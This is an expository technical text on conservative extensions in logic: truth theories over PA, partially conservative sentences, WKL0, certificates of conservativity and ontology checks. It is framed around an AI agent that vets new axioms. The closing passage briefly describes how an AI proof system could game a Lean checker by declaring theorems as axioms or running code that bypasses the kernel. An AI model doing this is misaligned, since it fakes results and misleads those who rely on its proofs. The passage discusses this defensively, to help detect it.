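CT⁻ is a natural example of an extension that is proof-theoretically conservative but not model-theoretically conservative. Lachlan proved that if a model of PA contains infinitely large numbers and True can be added to it so that the axioms of CT⁻ hold, the model is recursively saturated. Many models are not, including some with infinitely large numbers in which every object is the smallest one that satisfies some formula of L. If φ0(x), φ1(x), … are all the formulas of L, any finitely many of the conditions "x is not the smallest object that satisfies φ_i" exclude only finitely many objects, so some object in such a model meets them. But no object meets them all, so the model is not recursively saturated and can't be made into a model of CT⁻.

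*Disjunctions with stopping conditions* (Kossak and Wcisło, 2018) gives a more intuitive presentation of Lachlan's proof, which had a reputation for being hard to follow. Suppose a program lists conditions, each implying the ones before it, and for any finite number of them, some object meets them all. The rank of a formula γ(x) is the number of conditions that every object satisfying γ meets, which may be infinite. If nothing satisfies γ, its rank is −1.

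1. From any γ of finite rank, we can construct a formula of higher rank by cases: if γ fails to guarantee a certain condition, and guarantees all the earlier ones, the new formula is that condition.
2. Written out, this definition is an infinitely long sentence, and CT⁻ may assign the wrong truth value to an infinitely long disjunction. Kossak and Wcisło arrange the cases so that the first one that applies settles the matter after finitely many steps.
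3. Start with the formula x = x and repeat the construction d times, where d is an infinitely large number of the model.
4. If every formula in this sequence had finite rank, then counting back from the last one would give ranks that decrease forever, which is impossible.
5. So some formula has infinite rank, and any object that satisfies it meets all the conditions.

The theorem is easy to prove with induction for True, but Kossak and Wcisło call it surprising that it also holds without such induction. The result matters less for an agent than it might seem, because True has its intended meaning in the natural numbers and only some of the unintended models lack a truth predicate. The endlessly descending constants, by contrast, had no interpretation in the natural numbers.

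### Small additions that break conservativity

Enayat called the line between conservative and non-conservative additions to CT⁻ the "Tarski boundary". Specialists have misjudged where it lies. Enayat and Visser claimed in a 2011 working paper that CT⁻ stays conservative if we add disjunctive correctness, the principle that a finite disjunction is true exactly when at least one of its members is true. Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło found a gap in the argument in 2013, and Enayat and Pakhomov later proved the claim false.

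Disjunctive correctness for two disjuncts is one of the compositional axioms, and for a hundred disjuncts we can apply that axiom 99 times. But the full principle covers all lengths at once, including those that are infinitely large in some models. Enayat and Pakhomov proved that adding it to CT⁻ gives exactly the same theorems as adding bounded induction for True, which is induction restricted to formulas whose quantifiers range only over the numbers up to some limit. The resulting theory, CT0, proves Con(PA).

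Cieśliński and colleagues then showed that one half of the principle is enough, namely that if a disjunction is true, at least one of its members is true. From this they derived a form of induction. Suppose that in a sequence of sentences φ0, φ1, …, φc, the first is true, and whenever one is true, so is the next. To show that they are all true, let ψ0 be φ0, and let each later ψj be the disjunction of φj and the negations of all earlier ψ's.

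1. Suppose some ψj is false. Then j is not 0, φj is false, and the disjunction of the negations is false too.
2. By the compositional axiom for "or", ψ(j−1) is therefore true, and the disjunction of the negations of the ψ's before it is false. So φ(j−1) must be true.
3. But then φj is true, which is a contradiction. Hence every ψj is true.
4. Now suppose some φj is false. Since ψj is true, the disjunction of negations in it must be true. By the added principle, one of its members is true, so some ψi is false. This contradicts the third line, so every φj is true.

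The other half of the principle, that a disjunction with a true member is true, is conservative. To prove this, Cieśliński and colleagues built models in which every infinitely long disjunction is true, even "0 = 1 or 0 = 1 or …", so this half holds trivially. CT⁻ alone doesn't exclude such cases, which *Pathologies in satisfaction classes* (2023) presents as a sign of its weakness.

The status of several additions to CT⁻ is as follows:

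| Added principle | Conservative over PA? |
|---|---|
| Every induction axiom of PA is true | Yes |
| A disjunction with a true member is true | Yes |
| A true disjunction has a true member | No |
| Propositional logic leads from true sentences only to true sentences | No |
| Bounded induction for True | No |
| Everything PA proves is true | No |
| Every propositional tautology is true | Unknown in 2021 |

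The four non-conservative additions all give the same theory, CT0.

These results depend on how we write the axioms. The disjunctions above group their members to the left, as in "((φ0 or φ1) or φ2) or φ3". If we instead split each disjunction in the middle, and keep splitting the parts the same way, either half of disjunctive correctness is conservative by itself. We can satisfy one half by making all infinitely long disjunctions of this form true, and the other by making them all false. Together, the two halves prove Con(PA). An agent that checked each half against PA alone would approve both and gain new theorems in L. The theorem about combining extensions doesn't rule this out, because both halves contain the new symbol True.

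The axioms for "for every" and "for some" can refer to standard names of numbers or to arbitrary terms such as 2 + 3, and this choice also matters. Cieśliński and colleagues did not know whether bounded induction for True proves anything new in L when the axioms use arbitrary terms and there is no regularity axiom.

A truth predicate can handle very long disjunctions correctly without making the theory non-conservative. Enayat (2023), in *Curious Satisfaction Classes*, shows that for any number c in a countable recursively saturated model of PA, we can choose True so that disjunctive correctness holds for all disjunctions with codes below c. But no extension of CT⁻ that is conservative over PA can prove disjunctive correctness for all disjunctions.

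### Should a theory of truth be conservative?

Philosophers have argued about conservativity because of deflationism, the view that truth is only a logical device. On this view, the word "true" lets us endorse many sentences at once, as in "everything the witness said is true", but has no content of its own. If so, axioms about truth should presumably prove nothing new about numbers.

Shapiro (1998), in *Proof and Truth*, and Jeffrey Ketland, in a 1999 article, used this idea against deflationism. Ketland's argument has two conditions: a deflationary theory of truth should be conservative, and an adequate theory of truth should prove that all theorems of the base theory are true. Neil Tennant quotes both in *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. By Gödel's theorem, no theory with the compositional axioms can meet both conditions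 over a consistent base theory such as PA. Shapiro and Ketland concluded that truth has more content than deflationists allow.

Field (1999), in *Deflating the conservativeness argument*, replied that the new theorems come from extending induction to formulas with True. Field argued that induction holds for every property of numbers because of the nature of numbers, so the extra strength comes from facts about numbers and not from facts about truth. The contrast between CT⁻ and CT supports this reply, but the later work on disjunctions makes it less convincing. The principle that a true disjunction has a true member is about truth and doesn't mention induction, yet it has the same consequences as bounded induction. Field could answer that this principle applies to disjunctions of every finite length, and so still depends on which numbers count as finite.

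Tennant replied that a deflationist can express trust in PA without the word "true", by adopting the reflection axioms for PA. Ketland objected that this merely assumes what a theory of truth would prove. In a message from the same exchange, Ketland (2005) claimed that proving global reflection requires the compositional axioms with full induction, or something at least as strong. The results on CT0 show that bounded induction is enough to prove global reflection for PA, so Ketland's requirement is stronger than necessary.

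Tennant's proposal may help a deflationist, who can accept new theorems about numbers as long as truth isn't their source, but it doesn't help an agent bound by the acceptance rule, which excludes new theorems in L whatever their source.

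## Protecting only some kinds of statement

The acceptance rule rejects Con(T) and the reflection axioms even when they are true. A designer could relax it by requiring an extension to be conservative only for a class of sentences that matters for the agent's job. Suppose the agent manages a server whose behaviour we can describe as a computation. Then "this job halts" is a Σ1 sentence, "the server never enters the state that leaks passwords" is Π1, and "every request eventually gets an answer" is Π2. An extension that is conservative for one of these classes can still prove false sentences in another.

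### Two opposite extensions of PA

Georg Kreisel proved in 1962 that adding ¬Con(T) to a consistent theory T of the usual kind yields no new Π1 theorems. *A variety of partially conservative sentences* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2024) describes this result as a strengthening of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a Π1 sentence π.

1. Then PA + ¬π proves Con(PA), by turning the implication round.
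2. ¬π is a Σ1 sentence. PA can prove that if this sentence is true, then PA proves it. So PA + ¬π proves "PA proves ¬π".
3. If PA is consistent and proves ¬π, then adding ¬π to PA causes no contradiction. PA + ¬π can carry out this reasoning, so by the first two lines it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem PA + ¬π is inconsistent, so PA proves π.

Models give a more visual explanation. Inside any model of PA we can define a model of PA + ¬Con(PA). *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) includes a proof that the numbers of such an inner model begin with a copy of the original numbers, possibly followed by larger ones. One of the larger numbers may pass a check that no original number passed, which makes a new Σ1 sentence true. But any original number that fails a check is still there and still fails it, so a Π1 sentence that is true in the longer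 model is also true in the original one.

PA + ¬Con(PA) proves the false Σ1 sentence ¬Con(PA), so an agent with this theory expects a search for a contradiction in PA to eventually find one. Herreshoff's descending theories also prove a false Σ1 sentence, ¬Con(ZF).

By contrast, PA + Con(PA) proves the new Π1 sentence Con(PA), so the agent knows that the search for a contradiction in PA will never finish. But it proves no new Σ1 sentences. Its axioms are all true, so any Σ1 sentence it proves is true, and PA already proves every true Σ1 sentence.

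| Extension | New Σ1 theorems | New Π1 theorems |
|---|---|---|
| PA + ¬Con(PA) | some, all false | none |
| PA + Con(PA) | none | some, all true |

The "all false" and "all true" entries in the table hold for every consistent extension of PA, because PA already proves every true Σ1 sentence and no consistent extension of PA proves a false Π1 sentence.

### When conservativity for Σ1 sentences amounts to truth

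Suppose T contains PA and proves no false Σ1 sentences. Then an extension T′ of T is conservative for Σ1 sentences exactly when T′ also proves no false Σ1 sentences. If T′ is conservative, T proves every Σ1 theorem of T′, so these theorems are true. Conversely, if every Σ1 theorem of T′ is true, T proves each of them by calculation.

Judging this kind of conservativity is therefore no easier than judging whether the Σ1 theorems of T′ are true. The assumption about T is necessary, since a theory with false Σ1 theorems is a conservative extension of itself. Smorynski proved, and Kogure and Kurahashi also report, that adding Con(T) to T is conservative for Σ1 sentences if and only if all Σ1 theorems of T are true. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) becomes inconsistent when its own consistency statement is added, so the extended theory proves every Σ1 sentence.

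A theory that contains PA and has no false Σ1 theorems has no false Π2 theorems either. Suppose it proved "for every n some m passes the check", but no m passed for n = 7. It would then also prove "some m passes the check for 7", a false Σ1 sentence.

An extension can be conservative for Σ1 sentences and still prove new Π2 sentences. For example, adding Goodstein's theorem to PA adds a Π2 sentence that PA can't prove, but no new Σ1 theorems. Because Goodstein's theorem is true, the extension proves only true Σ1 sentences, and PA already proves all of those.

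Conservativity for Π1 sentences is stricter than truth requires. Among consistent extensions of PA, it rules out only those that prove new true Π1 sentences. It is useful mainly as a guarantee of consistency, because 0 = 1 is a Π1 sentence and a Π1-conservative extension of T can't prove it unless T does.

### A supply of false axioms

Guaspari (1979), in *Partially conservative extensions of arithmetic*, asked when a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes can be conservative over T for a given class. The answer uses classes Σn and Πn, which alternate "some" and "every" n times, with Σn starting with "some" and Πn with "every". Guaspari proved that for every consistent T that extends PA and has a mechanically recognisable set of axioms, and for every n ≥ 1:

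- some Σn sentence that T does not prove is conservative over T for Πn sentences
- some Πn sentence that T does not prove is conservative over T for Σn sentences

When n = 1, the first part implies that there is always a false axiom that adds no new Π1 theorems, because any Σ1 sentence that T doesn't prove is false. Kreisel's example doesn't establish this for every T. Once an agent has adopted ¬Con(PA), its theory proves its own inconsistency, so adding a statement of that inconsistency changes nothing. By Guaspari's theorem, there is still another false Σ1 sentence that the agent could adopt, and another after that, so a rule that protects only Π1 sentences always allows more false axioms.

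A single false axiom can pass this test for several agents with different theories. *On Guaspari's problem about partially conservative sentences* (2019) proves that for any finite family of consistent theories of this kind, some Σn sentence is unprovable in each of them and Πn-conservative over each. Kurahashi and Visser (2026), in *Extensional Independence*, construct one formula that supplies a suitable Σ1 sentence for every consistent theory PA + φ. If PA proves that φ and ψ are equivalent, then PA + φ proves that the sentences for φ and ψ are equivalent.

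Later evidence from computations can't refute such an axiom. Kogure and Kurahashi (2025), in *Doubly partially conservative sentences*, note that a sentence is conservative over T for Π1 sentences exactly when T cannot refute it from any set of Σ1 sentences consistent with T. A record that a program has halted establishes a Σ1 sentence. An agent that has added ¬Con(PA) to PA can therefore collect any number of such records without reaching a contradiction.

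Robert Solovay strengthened Guaspari's theorem by showing that for each n there is a Σn sentence that is conservative for Πn sentences and whose negation is conservative for Σn sentences. For PA and n = 1, ¬Con(PA) has this property. Two agents that start with PA could therefore adopt contradictory axioms if one protects Π1 sentences and the other protects Σ1 sentences.

Protecting both classes doesn't prevent such a conflict. Kogure and Kurahashi proved in 2025 that there is always a Σ2 sentence φ such that adding either φ or ¬φ to T proves no new Σ1 sentences, Π1 sentences, or sentences built from these with "and", "or" and "not". A proof is *assisted* if it may use a true Σ1 sentence and a true Π1 sentence as well as the axioms of T. φ refers to itself and is equivalent to "there is an assisted proof of ¬φ, and no assisted proof of φ has a smaller code".

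To show that φ adds no theorems of this kind, we need only consider sentences of the form "σ or π", where σ is Σ1 and π is Π1. Suppose T + φ proves "σ or π".

1. T then proves ¬φ from ¬σ and ¬π. Since ¬σ is Π1 and ¬π is Σ1, this gives an assisted proof of ¬φ if σ and π are both false. Let p be its code.
2. Reason in T, and suppose that σ, π and φ are all false. No number below p codes an assisted proof of φ, because T proves, for each particular number, that if it codes such a proof, then φ is true. So φ's condition holds and φ is true, which is a contradiction.
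3. T therefore proves that if σ and π are both false, φ is true. But T also proves that φ implies "σ or π". So T proves "σ or π" without φ.

The argument for ¬φ is similar. If all Σ1 theorems of T are true, then so are those of T + ¬φ, and by the earlier argument so are its Π2 theorems. These include ¬φ, so φ is false. Under a rule that protects Σ1 and Π1 sentences, an agent would still accept whichever of φ and ¬φ it considered first. Accepting φ would do limited harm, because the Σ1 and Π2 theorems of T + φ are all true, but the agent would be wrong about φ itself.

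### The axiom of choice

Two well-known axioms about infinite sets fail the full acceptance rule but add no new theorems within certain classes of sentences. The axiom of choice states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. If ZF is consistent, it doesn't prove this axiom, but adding the axiom to form ZFC yields no new arithmetical theorems, meaning theorems only about natural numbers.

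The proof uses Kurt Gödel's constructible sets, which we build in stages, adding at each stage only the sets we can define from the one before. In any model of ZF, the constructible sets form a model of ZFC, because the order of construction lets us choose a member from each nonempty set. This inner model has the same natural numbers as the original, so the same arithmetical sentences are true in both. If ZFC proves an arithmetical sentence, that sentence is therefore true in every model of ZF, so ZF proves it too.

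In the mailing-list message *Foundational Challenge*, Shipman (2020) recommends this result as one that mathematicians can easily quote and apply, and asks whether it still holds for weaker base theories, such as Zermelo's original set theory. An agent whose licensing sentences are all arithmetical, as in Fallenstein's model, could add the axiom of choice to ZF without gaining any permissions.

### Weak Kőnig's lemma

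Weak Kőnig's lemma concerns trees whose nodes are finite strings of 0s and 1s, with each string extending the one below it by a digit. It states that any such tree with infinitely many nodes has an infinite path. According to *More conservativity for weak Kőnig's lemma* (Freund and Uftring, 2024), the lemma amounts to the compactness of the interval from 0 to 1, a basic fact of analysis. A program may be able to list an infinite tree even though no program can follow an infinite path through it.

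The usual base theory for studying the lemma is RCA0, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that guarantees, roughly, only the sets a program can compute. Adding the lemma gives WKL0. Leo Harrington proved that WKL0 has no new theorems of the form "every set of numbers has property P", where P mentions no other sets. His proof starts with a countable model of RCA0 and adds infinite paths through its trees. This adds sets but no numbers, so sentences about numbers keep their truth values.

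Harvey Friedman proved that WKL0 is conservative over primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) for Π2 sentences. It is not conservative for all arithmetical sentences, because it includes induction for Σ1 formulas, which PRA lacks. *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018) describes Wilfried Sieg's later procedure for turning a WKL0 proof of a Π2 sentence into a PRA proof of it. Mathematicians can therefore use theorems of WKL0, such as the Heine–Borel covering theorem, as lemmas in proving results about finite objects.

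Suppose the agent starts with PRA, and WKL0 proves that the server answers every request. PRA then proves it too. We can extract from the PRA proof a program that computes a time limit for each request, using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start. So the agent can reason about infinite paths that no program can compute and still get a time limit that a program can compute.

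*$\Pi^0_4$ conservation of a Carlson-Simpson lemma for 1-variable words* (2026) extends Friedman's result by showing that the theory remains conservative over PRA for Π2 sentences even when we add a version of the Carlson–Simpson lemma, a combinatorial principle about colourings of words.

### Choosing a class for the licensing sentences

These theorems aren't about agents, so the following advice is an inference from them and not a published recommendation. It assumes that T contains PA, that all Σ1 theorems of T are true, and that the goal G is a sentence of arithmetic. The action sentence b is Σ1, as before.

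The class of "b → G" depends on the class of the goal G. If G is Π1, so is "b → G", because it means that there is no pair of numbers where the first records the program returning b and the second fails the check for G. If G is Σ1, "b → G" is Π2, because it means that for every record of the program returning b, some number passes the check for G. If G is Π2, "b → G" is also Π2.

| Goal G | Class of "b → G" | Enough to keep permissions reliable | Enough to add no permissions |
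|---|---|---|---|
| the job halts (Σ1) | Π2 | conservative for Σ1 | conservative for Π2 |
| the server never leaks passwords (Π1) | Π1 | consistent | conservative for Π1 |
| every request gets an answer (Π2) | Π2 | conservative for Σ1 | conservative for Π2 |

A designer who mainly wants to avoid false permissions should protect Σ1 sentences. Protecting them is enough for all three kinds of goal and allows every true axiom, including Con(T) when T is consistent. Protecting Π1 sentences would be a mistake for an agent with a Σ1 or Π2 goal, because it allows ¬Con(PA) as an axiom.

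A designer who wants to review every new permission should protect the whole class that contains the licensing sentences. Protecting Π2 sentences covers all three goals, because every Σ1 or Π1 sentence is equivalent to a Π2 sentence. However, the agent must then refuse true and useful axioms such as Goodstein's theorem.

For Σ1 goals, the weaker protection restricts actions more than the table suggests. Suppose T′ is conservative over T for Σ1 sentences, and the agent takes action b after proving "b → G" in T′. Then b is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves it, and T′ proves both b and G. Since G is Σ1, T also proves G, and hence "b → G". T therefore already permitted every action the agent takes, provided b describes the program that is actually running.

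These tests do not protect the original agent at the gate, whose language has separate symbols for switches. The false axiom "pressing the right switch opens the gate" adds no arithmetical theorems, because we can keep the numbers of any model and change only the wiring to make the axiom true. It would therefore pass the tests for Σ1, Π1 and Π2 sentences and still let the agent press the wrong switch. To use these classes, the designer must either describe the switches and the gate as a computation, so that the goal becomes a sentence of arithmetic, or extend the protected class to include sentences about switches.

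## How an agent can check that an extension is conservative

An agent can follow the acceptance rule only if it can tell which extensions are conservative. T′ is conservative over T if, for every proof in T′ of a sentence of L, there is a proof of the same sentence in T. A machine can check both proofs, so conservativity is a Π2 statement. But if T′ proves a sentence φ of L and a long search finds no proof of φ in T, the agent can't tell whether to reject T′ or keep searching.

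### Why no general test exists

Suppose T is PA and a server receives requests numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each n, we add the axiom "the server eventually answers request n", which is a Σ1 sentence. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence and no false one, so the extension is conservative exactly when the server answers every request. We could therefore use a general test for conservativity to decide whether an arbitrary program halts on every input.

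We can put any Π2 sentence in the form "this server answers every request". Deciding conservativity is therefore Π2-complete, which means that it is a Π2 problem and we can mechanically turn every other Π2 problem into a case of it. This makes it harder than the halting problem, so even a machine that could look up whether a given program halts on a given input couldn't always decide conservativity correctly.

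This example adds infinitely many axioms. If the agent adds a single axiom with no new symbols, the extension is conservative exactly when T proves the axiom, so a search for a proof will confirm every conservative case. In theories of numbers and sets of numbers, checking a single axiom can still be as hard as the general problem if the agent only needs to rule out new theorems of a certain form. *On Maximum Conservative Extensions* studies axioms of the form "for every set X there is a set Y such that …", added to RCA0 with various amounts of induction, and proves that the set of those that add no theorems of the form "every set of numbers has property P" is Π2-complete. *An isomorphism theorem for models of Weak König's Lemma without primitive recursion* (2021) proves the same for weaker base theories.

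An agent can accept an extension that comes with a certificate, which is machine-checkable evidence that the extension is conservative. But no reliable system of certificates covers every conservative extension. If one did, a program could list all the conservative extensions by going through all possible certificates, but the set of conservative extensions is Π2-complete, so no program can list it. An agent that requires certificates will therefore refuse some conservative extensions.

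### Approved forms

An agent can most easily check that an extension is conservative by looking at the form of the new axioms. The agent compares them with a list of approved patterns, such as those for definitions, and checks the side conditions, some of which require a proof in T.

The agent has to trust the program that makes the comparison and the general theorem that the pattern is conservative. It also has to check that the theorem applies to its own base theory, since the result about type definitions in HOL fails over some sets of axioms. This method misses conservative extensions that aren't on the list, such as the trust axioms for κ and the compositional axioms for truth, neither of which is a definition.

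### Translations

A translation certificate contains an expression of L to replace each new symbol, and a proof in T of each new axiom after the replacement. The agent needs to trust only its existing proof checker and the routine that makes the replacements. An extension with such a certificate is syntactically conservative, which Rabe considers the strongest reasonable notion of conservativity.

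The certificate misses some simple conservative extensions. In one of Rabe's examples, the old theory describes 0 and the successor function S, and the extension adds a symbol for addition with the axioms x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). In the natural numbers, these axioms determine "+" uniquely, but no formula of the old language expresses it, so the certificate has no formula to substitute for "+".

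A program that converts whole proofs can work even when replacing symbols doesn't. For example, no formula of L can replace the truth predicate, but Leigh's method of rewriting derivations converts proofs that use the compositional axioms into proofs in T, as long as induction doesn't apply to formulas containing the truth predicate.

The agent could ask for a proof that the converter always works, as Artemov recommends for new rules. It could also run an unverified converter on each proof and give the output to the checker for T, which catches the converter's mistakes as HOL's kernel catches those of its tools. If the checker accepts the output, the agent has a proof in T of "b → G" and no longer relies on T′. It could therefore search for proofs in an extension that nobody has shown to be conservative, and act only on those whose converted versions pass the checker. The main drawback is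 that the converted proof may be far too long to write out.

### Proofs that models expand

The third kind of certificate is a proof, usually in set theory, that every model of T expands to a model of T′. This works for the addition example. A model of the old theory contains the ordinary numbers and may also contain extra chains of objects, each endless in both directions. We define x + y as the result of applying S to x y times if y is an ordinary number, and as y if y is in an extra chain. Both axioms then hold, so every model expands, provided that the extension doesn't also add induction for formulas that contain "+".

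The agent checks such a proof with a checker for set theory, and whether the proof exists may depend on which axioms of set theory the checker accepts. In another of Rabe's examples, T has the axiom that a function f from one kind of object to another reaches every object of the second kind. T′ adds a function r that picks, for each such object y, some x with f(x) = y. ZFC proves that every model of T expands to a model of T′, but ZF doesn't, because choosing all the values of r at once may require the axiom of choice.

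This difference doesn't affect the conclusion the agent needs. "T′ is conservative over T" is a sentence of arithmetic, and ZFC proves no arithmetical sentences that ZF doesn't, so there must be another proof in ZF. One such proof uses only models whose objects are natural numbers, where r can pick the smallest suitable x.

A certificate of this kind misses extensions such as the compositional axioms for truth, which are conservative even though some models of T can't be expanded with a truth predicate that satisfies them. It also doesn't provide proofs in T of the old-language sentences that the extension proves. The agent knows that a search for such a proof will succeed, but not how long it will take.

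A general proof of conservativity in a theory V has a Π2 sentence as its conclusion, and this sentence is true if V contains PA and has no false Σ1 theorems. The agent therefore doesn't have to believe everything that V proves about infinite sets, but the condition on Σ1 theorems is essential. PA + ¬Con(PA) verifies every rule and proves that all its own extensions are conservative, so an agent that relied on its proofs would approve every proposal. A translation certificate doesn't have this weakness, because it consists of actual proofs of the translated axioms.

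### Ontologies

Conservativity is decidable when the language is weak enough. Most of the known cases are description logics, which people use to write ontologies. A description logic has concepts, such as "web service", and roles, which are relations such as "has as input". Its axioms state that everything in one concept also belongs to another. The healthcare ontology SNOMED CT has more than 300,000 concept names, so no one can check the effects of a change by reading the whole ontology (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018, *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*).

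Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006), in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, proposed conservativity as a test for such changes. Their example starts with an ontology in which every web service has a provider, an input and an output. A developer makes two additions:

1. "My web service" is a web service that takes an integer and an array as inputs, and nothing is both an integer and an array.
2. My web service also takes a user ID as input, and a user ID is neither an integer nor an array.

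The first addition is conservative. The second is not conservative over the ontology that includes the first, because it rules out "my web service, with only integers and arrays as inputs", which was possible before. Ghilardi and colleagues call this a witness concept. The developer can use it to decide whether the change was intended.

An agent could use the same test for its axioms about the gate. If T does not determine what right switches do, and someone proposes the axiom "every right switch opens a gate", the test can return the witness "a right switch that opens no gate". This shows a designer which possibility the axiom excludes.

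### How the decision procedure works

Ghilardi and colleagues studied the description logic ALC, which builds concepts with "and", "or", "not", and statements about some or all of the objects related to a given one. Lutz, Walther and Wolter (2007), in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*, extended the result to ALCQI, which can also count related objects and reverse relations. In outline, their procedure works as follows:

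1. A type records, for each concept that occurs in the axioms, whether an object belongs to it. There are only finitely many types.
2. An extension fails to be conservative exactly when some finite tree, which describes an object and its surroundings in the old vocabulary, fits into a model of the old ontology but into no model of the new one.
3. For each tree, the procedure needs to remember only a type that the root can have under the old axioms and the set of types that it can have under the new ones.
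4. It works out these records for small trees and combines them into records for larger trees. There are finitely many possible records, so eventually no new ones appear.
5. If some record has an empty set of new types, its tree no longer fits anywhere, and the extension is not conservative.

The procedure can take so long because n concepts can give 2^n types and 2^(2^n) sets of types. A problem is in the class 2ExpTime if it can be solved in time at most 2^(2^p), where p is a polynomial in the size of the input, and in ExpTime if 2^p is enough. A problem in such a class is complete if it is as hard as any other problem in the class. Deciding conservativity is 2ExpTime-complete for ALC, whereas deciding whether a statement follows from an ALC ontology is ExpTime-complete.

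Ghilardi and colleagues found that the new axioms account for most of the extra time. If the old ontology has size m and the additions have size k, the check takes time at most 2^(p(m) × 2^p(k)), where p is a polynomial. Checking a few axioms added to a large ontology is therefore not much harder than answering an ordinary question. This advantage disappears if the developer wants to protect only part of the old vocabulary, because the time can then be double exponential in m even for a single fixed addition. Witness concepts can also be useless in practice, since the length of the shortest one may be triple exponential in the size of the axioms.

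### Where decidability ends

Small changes in what a logic can express make a large difference:

| Logic | What it can express | Deciding conservativity |
|---|---|---|
| EL | "and", "is related to some" | ExpTime-complete |
| EL with inverse roles | the same, with reversed relations | 2ExpTime-complete |
| ALC | EL with "not", and so also "or" and "only" | 2ExpTime-complete |
| ALCQI | ALC with counting and reversed relations | 2ExpTime-complete |
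| ALCQIO | ALCQI with names for individual objects | undecidable |

*The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL* (2014) summarizes the result for EL, and Jung, Lutz and colleagues report the one for EL with inverse roles in *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles* (2020). ALCQIO is part of OWL DL, a standard language for ontologies on the web, so conservativity is undecidable for OWL DL too.

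The same addition can be conservative in one logic and not in another. In an example by Lutz and colleagues, an ontology contains the axiom that every lecture has a subject. A developer adds that introductory lectures on theoretical computer science cover automata theory and complexity theory, which are different subjects, so such a lecture must now have at least two. ALCQI can express this new consequence in the old vocabulary because it can count. ALC with inverse relations can't, and the addition is conservative in that logic. An agent that checks its ontology in a weak logic and then reasons from it in full first-order logic may therefore gain theorems the check didn't cover.

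A similar problem can arise when the agent adds observations. In first-order logic, if T′ with an observed fact α proves ψ, and both are in L, then T′ proves "if α, then ψ". By conservativity T proves this too, so T with α proves ψ. This argument fails in a description logic that cannot state "if α, then ψ", and Lutz and colleagues point out that a query about recorded facts may have new answers after a conservative addition. This cannot happen if every model of T expands to a model of T′, but testing for that condition is undecidable even in EL, and in ALC it is harder than any Σn or Πn problem.

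A simple example shows how the two tests differ. Suppose the old axioms say that every object has an r-successor and an s-successor, and the extension adds that every object has an r-successor inside a new concept A and an s-successor outside it. The extension proves no new ALC statements in the old vocabulary. But in a model whose only object is its own r-successor and s-successor, that object would have to be both inside and outside A, so no choice of A works.

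No program can decide conservativity in two larger parts of first-order logic, the two-variable fragment and the guarded fragment, although programs can decide what follows from given axioms in either one. The two-variable fragment allows only the variables x and y. In the guarded fragment, "for every" and "for some" may range only over objects that some relation links to those already under discussion. *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments* proves that conservativity is undecidable in both, and in any part of first-order logic that contains either one. For sentences that satisfy both restrictions, the problem is decidable and 2ExpTime-complete.

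The proof for the guarded fragment uses a machine M that has two counters and can add 1 to either counter or subtract 1 from it. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine halts.

1. The old theory describes records of M's run. It requires a starting point with both counters at 0, and a next step after every step that isn't final. It doesn't require the counters to change correctly.
2. The added axiom uses new symbols to state that the run never ends or that some step changes a counter incorrectly.
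3. If M halts, a sentence in the old vocabulary can describe its entire correct run. The old theory allows this sentence and the new axiom refutes it, so the extension is not conservative.
4. If M never halts, every model of the old theory contains an endless run or an error. The new symbols can then be interpreted to make the axiom true, so the extension is conservative.

Because ordinary consequence is decidable in these fragments, the agent can go through the sentences of L one by one and test whether each follows from T′ but not from T. This search finds a counterexample if the extension isn't conservative and never ends if it is, so conservativity is a Π1 problem here instead of a Π2 one.

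### Partial checks and forgetting

Ontology developers often run only a partial check. *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) compares only how the original terms fit into a hierarchy before and after combining two ontologies. This comparison would miss the effect of the user ID in the web-service example, because the witness there is a compound concept and the hierarchy of named concepts stays the same.

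*From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) reports a check of 14 classes and 17 properties for planning renovations that were added to a vocabulary about buildings. The software derives the consequences of the addition with a simplified set of rules. Any new consequence it finds is a real change of meaning, but finding none doesn't prove that the extension is conservative. In this case it found none, and the planning step that included the check took a median of 0.72 seconds. The developers also ran a separate reasoning program on the combined ontology. Such a check can help an agent reject bad proposals quickly.

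Complete checks are practical for some restricted ontologies. In *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, Konev, Ludwig and Wolter present a tool that finds the logical differences between two EL ontologies that have no circular definitions. They tested it on versions of the National Cancer Institute's ontology, which has more than 100,000 concept names. According to Botoeva and colleagues, polynomial-time algorithms exist for EL ontologies of this kind.

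Another method is to compute everything T′ implies in the old vocabulary. Logicians call the result a "uniform interpolant" and the process "forgetting" the new symbols. If T proves each axiom of the interpolant, T′ is conservative over T. A designer could also use the interpolant to see everything the agent would come to accept in the old vocabulary.

The list can be infinite. Suppose that every backup is a mirrored file and every mirrored file has a copy that is also a mirrored file. If we forget "mirrored file", we can still conclude that every backup has a copy, which has a copy, and so on without end. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* uses axioms of this form to show that no finite set of ALC axioms and no single first-order sentence has exactly these consequences. When a finite interpolant exists, it can be triple exponential in the size of the ontology. But several tools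 compute interpolants for large realistic ontologies. When no finite interpolant exists, they either stop at a chosen depth or add symbols that can express the endless pattern.

### Axiom lists for AI-written proofs

Description logics are too weak for an agent that reasons about its own source code. Such an agent needs something closer to the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, in which AI systems also write proofs. Lean users usually check which axioms a theorem depends on, not whether an extension is conservative. The command "#print axioms" traces a proof back through all the lemmas and definitions it uses and lists the axioms. For ordinary mathematics the list contains at most three axioms, two about equality and one a form of the axiom of choice. If the author has filled a gap in the proof with the placeholder "sorry", the list includes an extra axiom.

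A system that learns to produce whatever the checker accepts can most easily "prove" a theorem by declaring it as an axiom, and the list of axioms exposes this. A Lean file can also contain code that runs while Lean processes the file, and such code could record a theorem without submitting it to the kernel. An independent checker can guard against this by rechecking the finished proofs outside the process that produced them.

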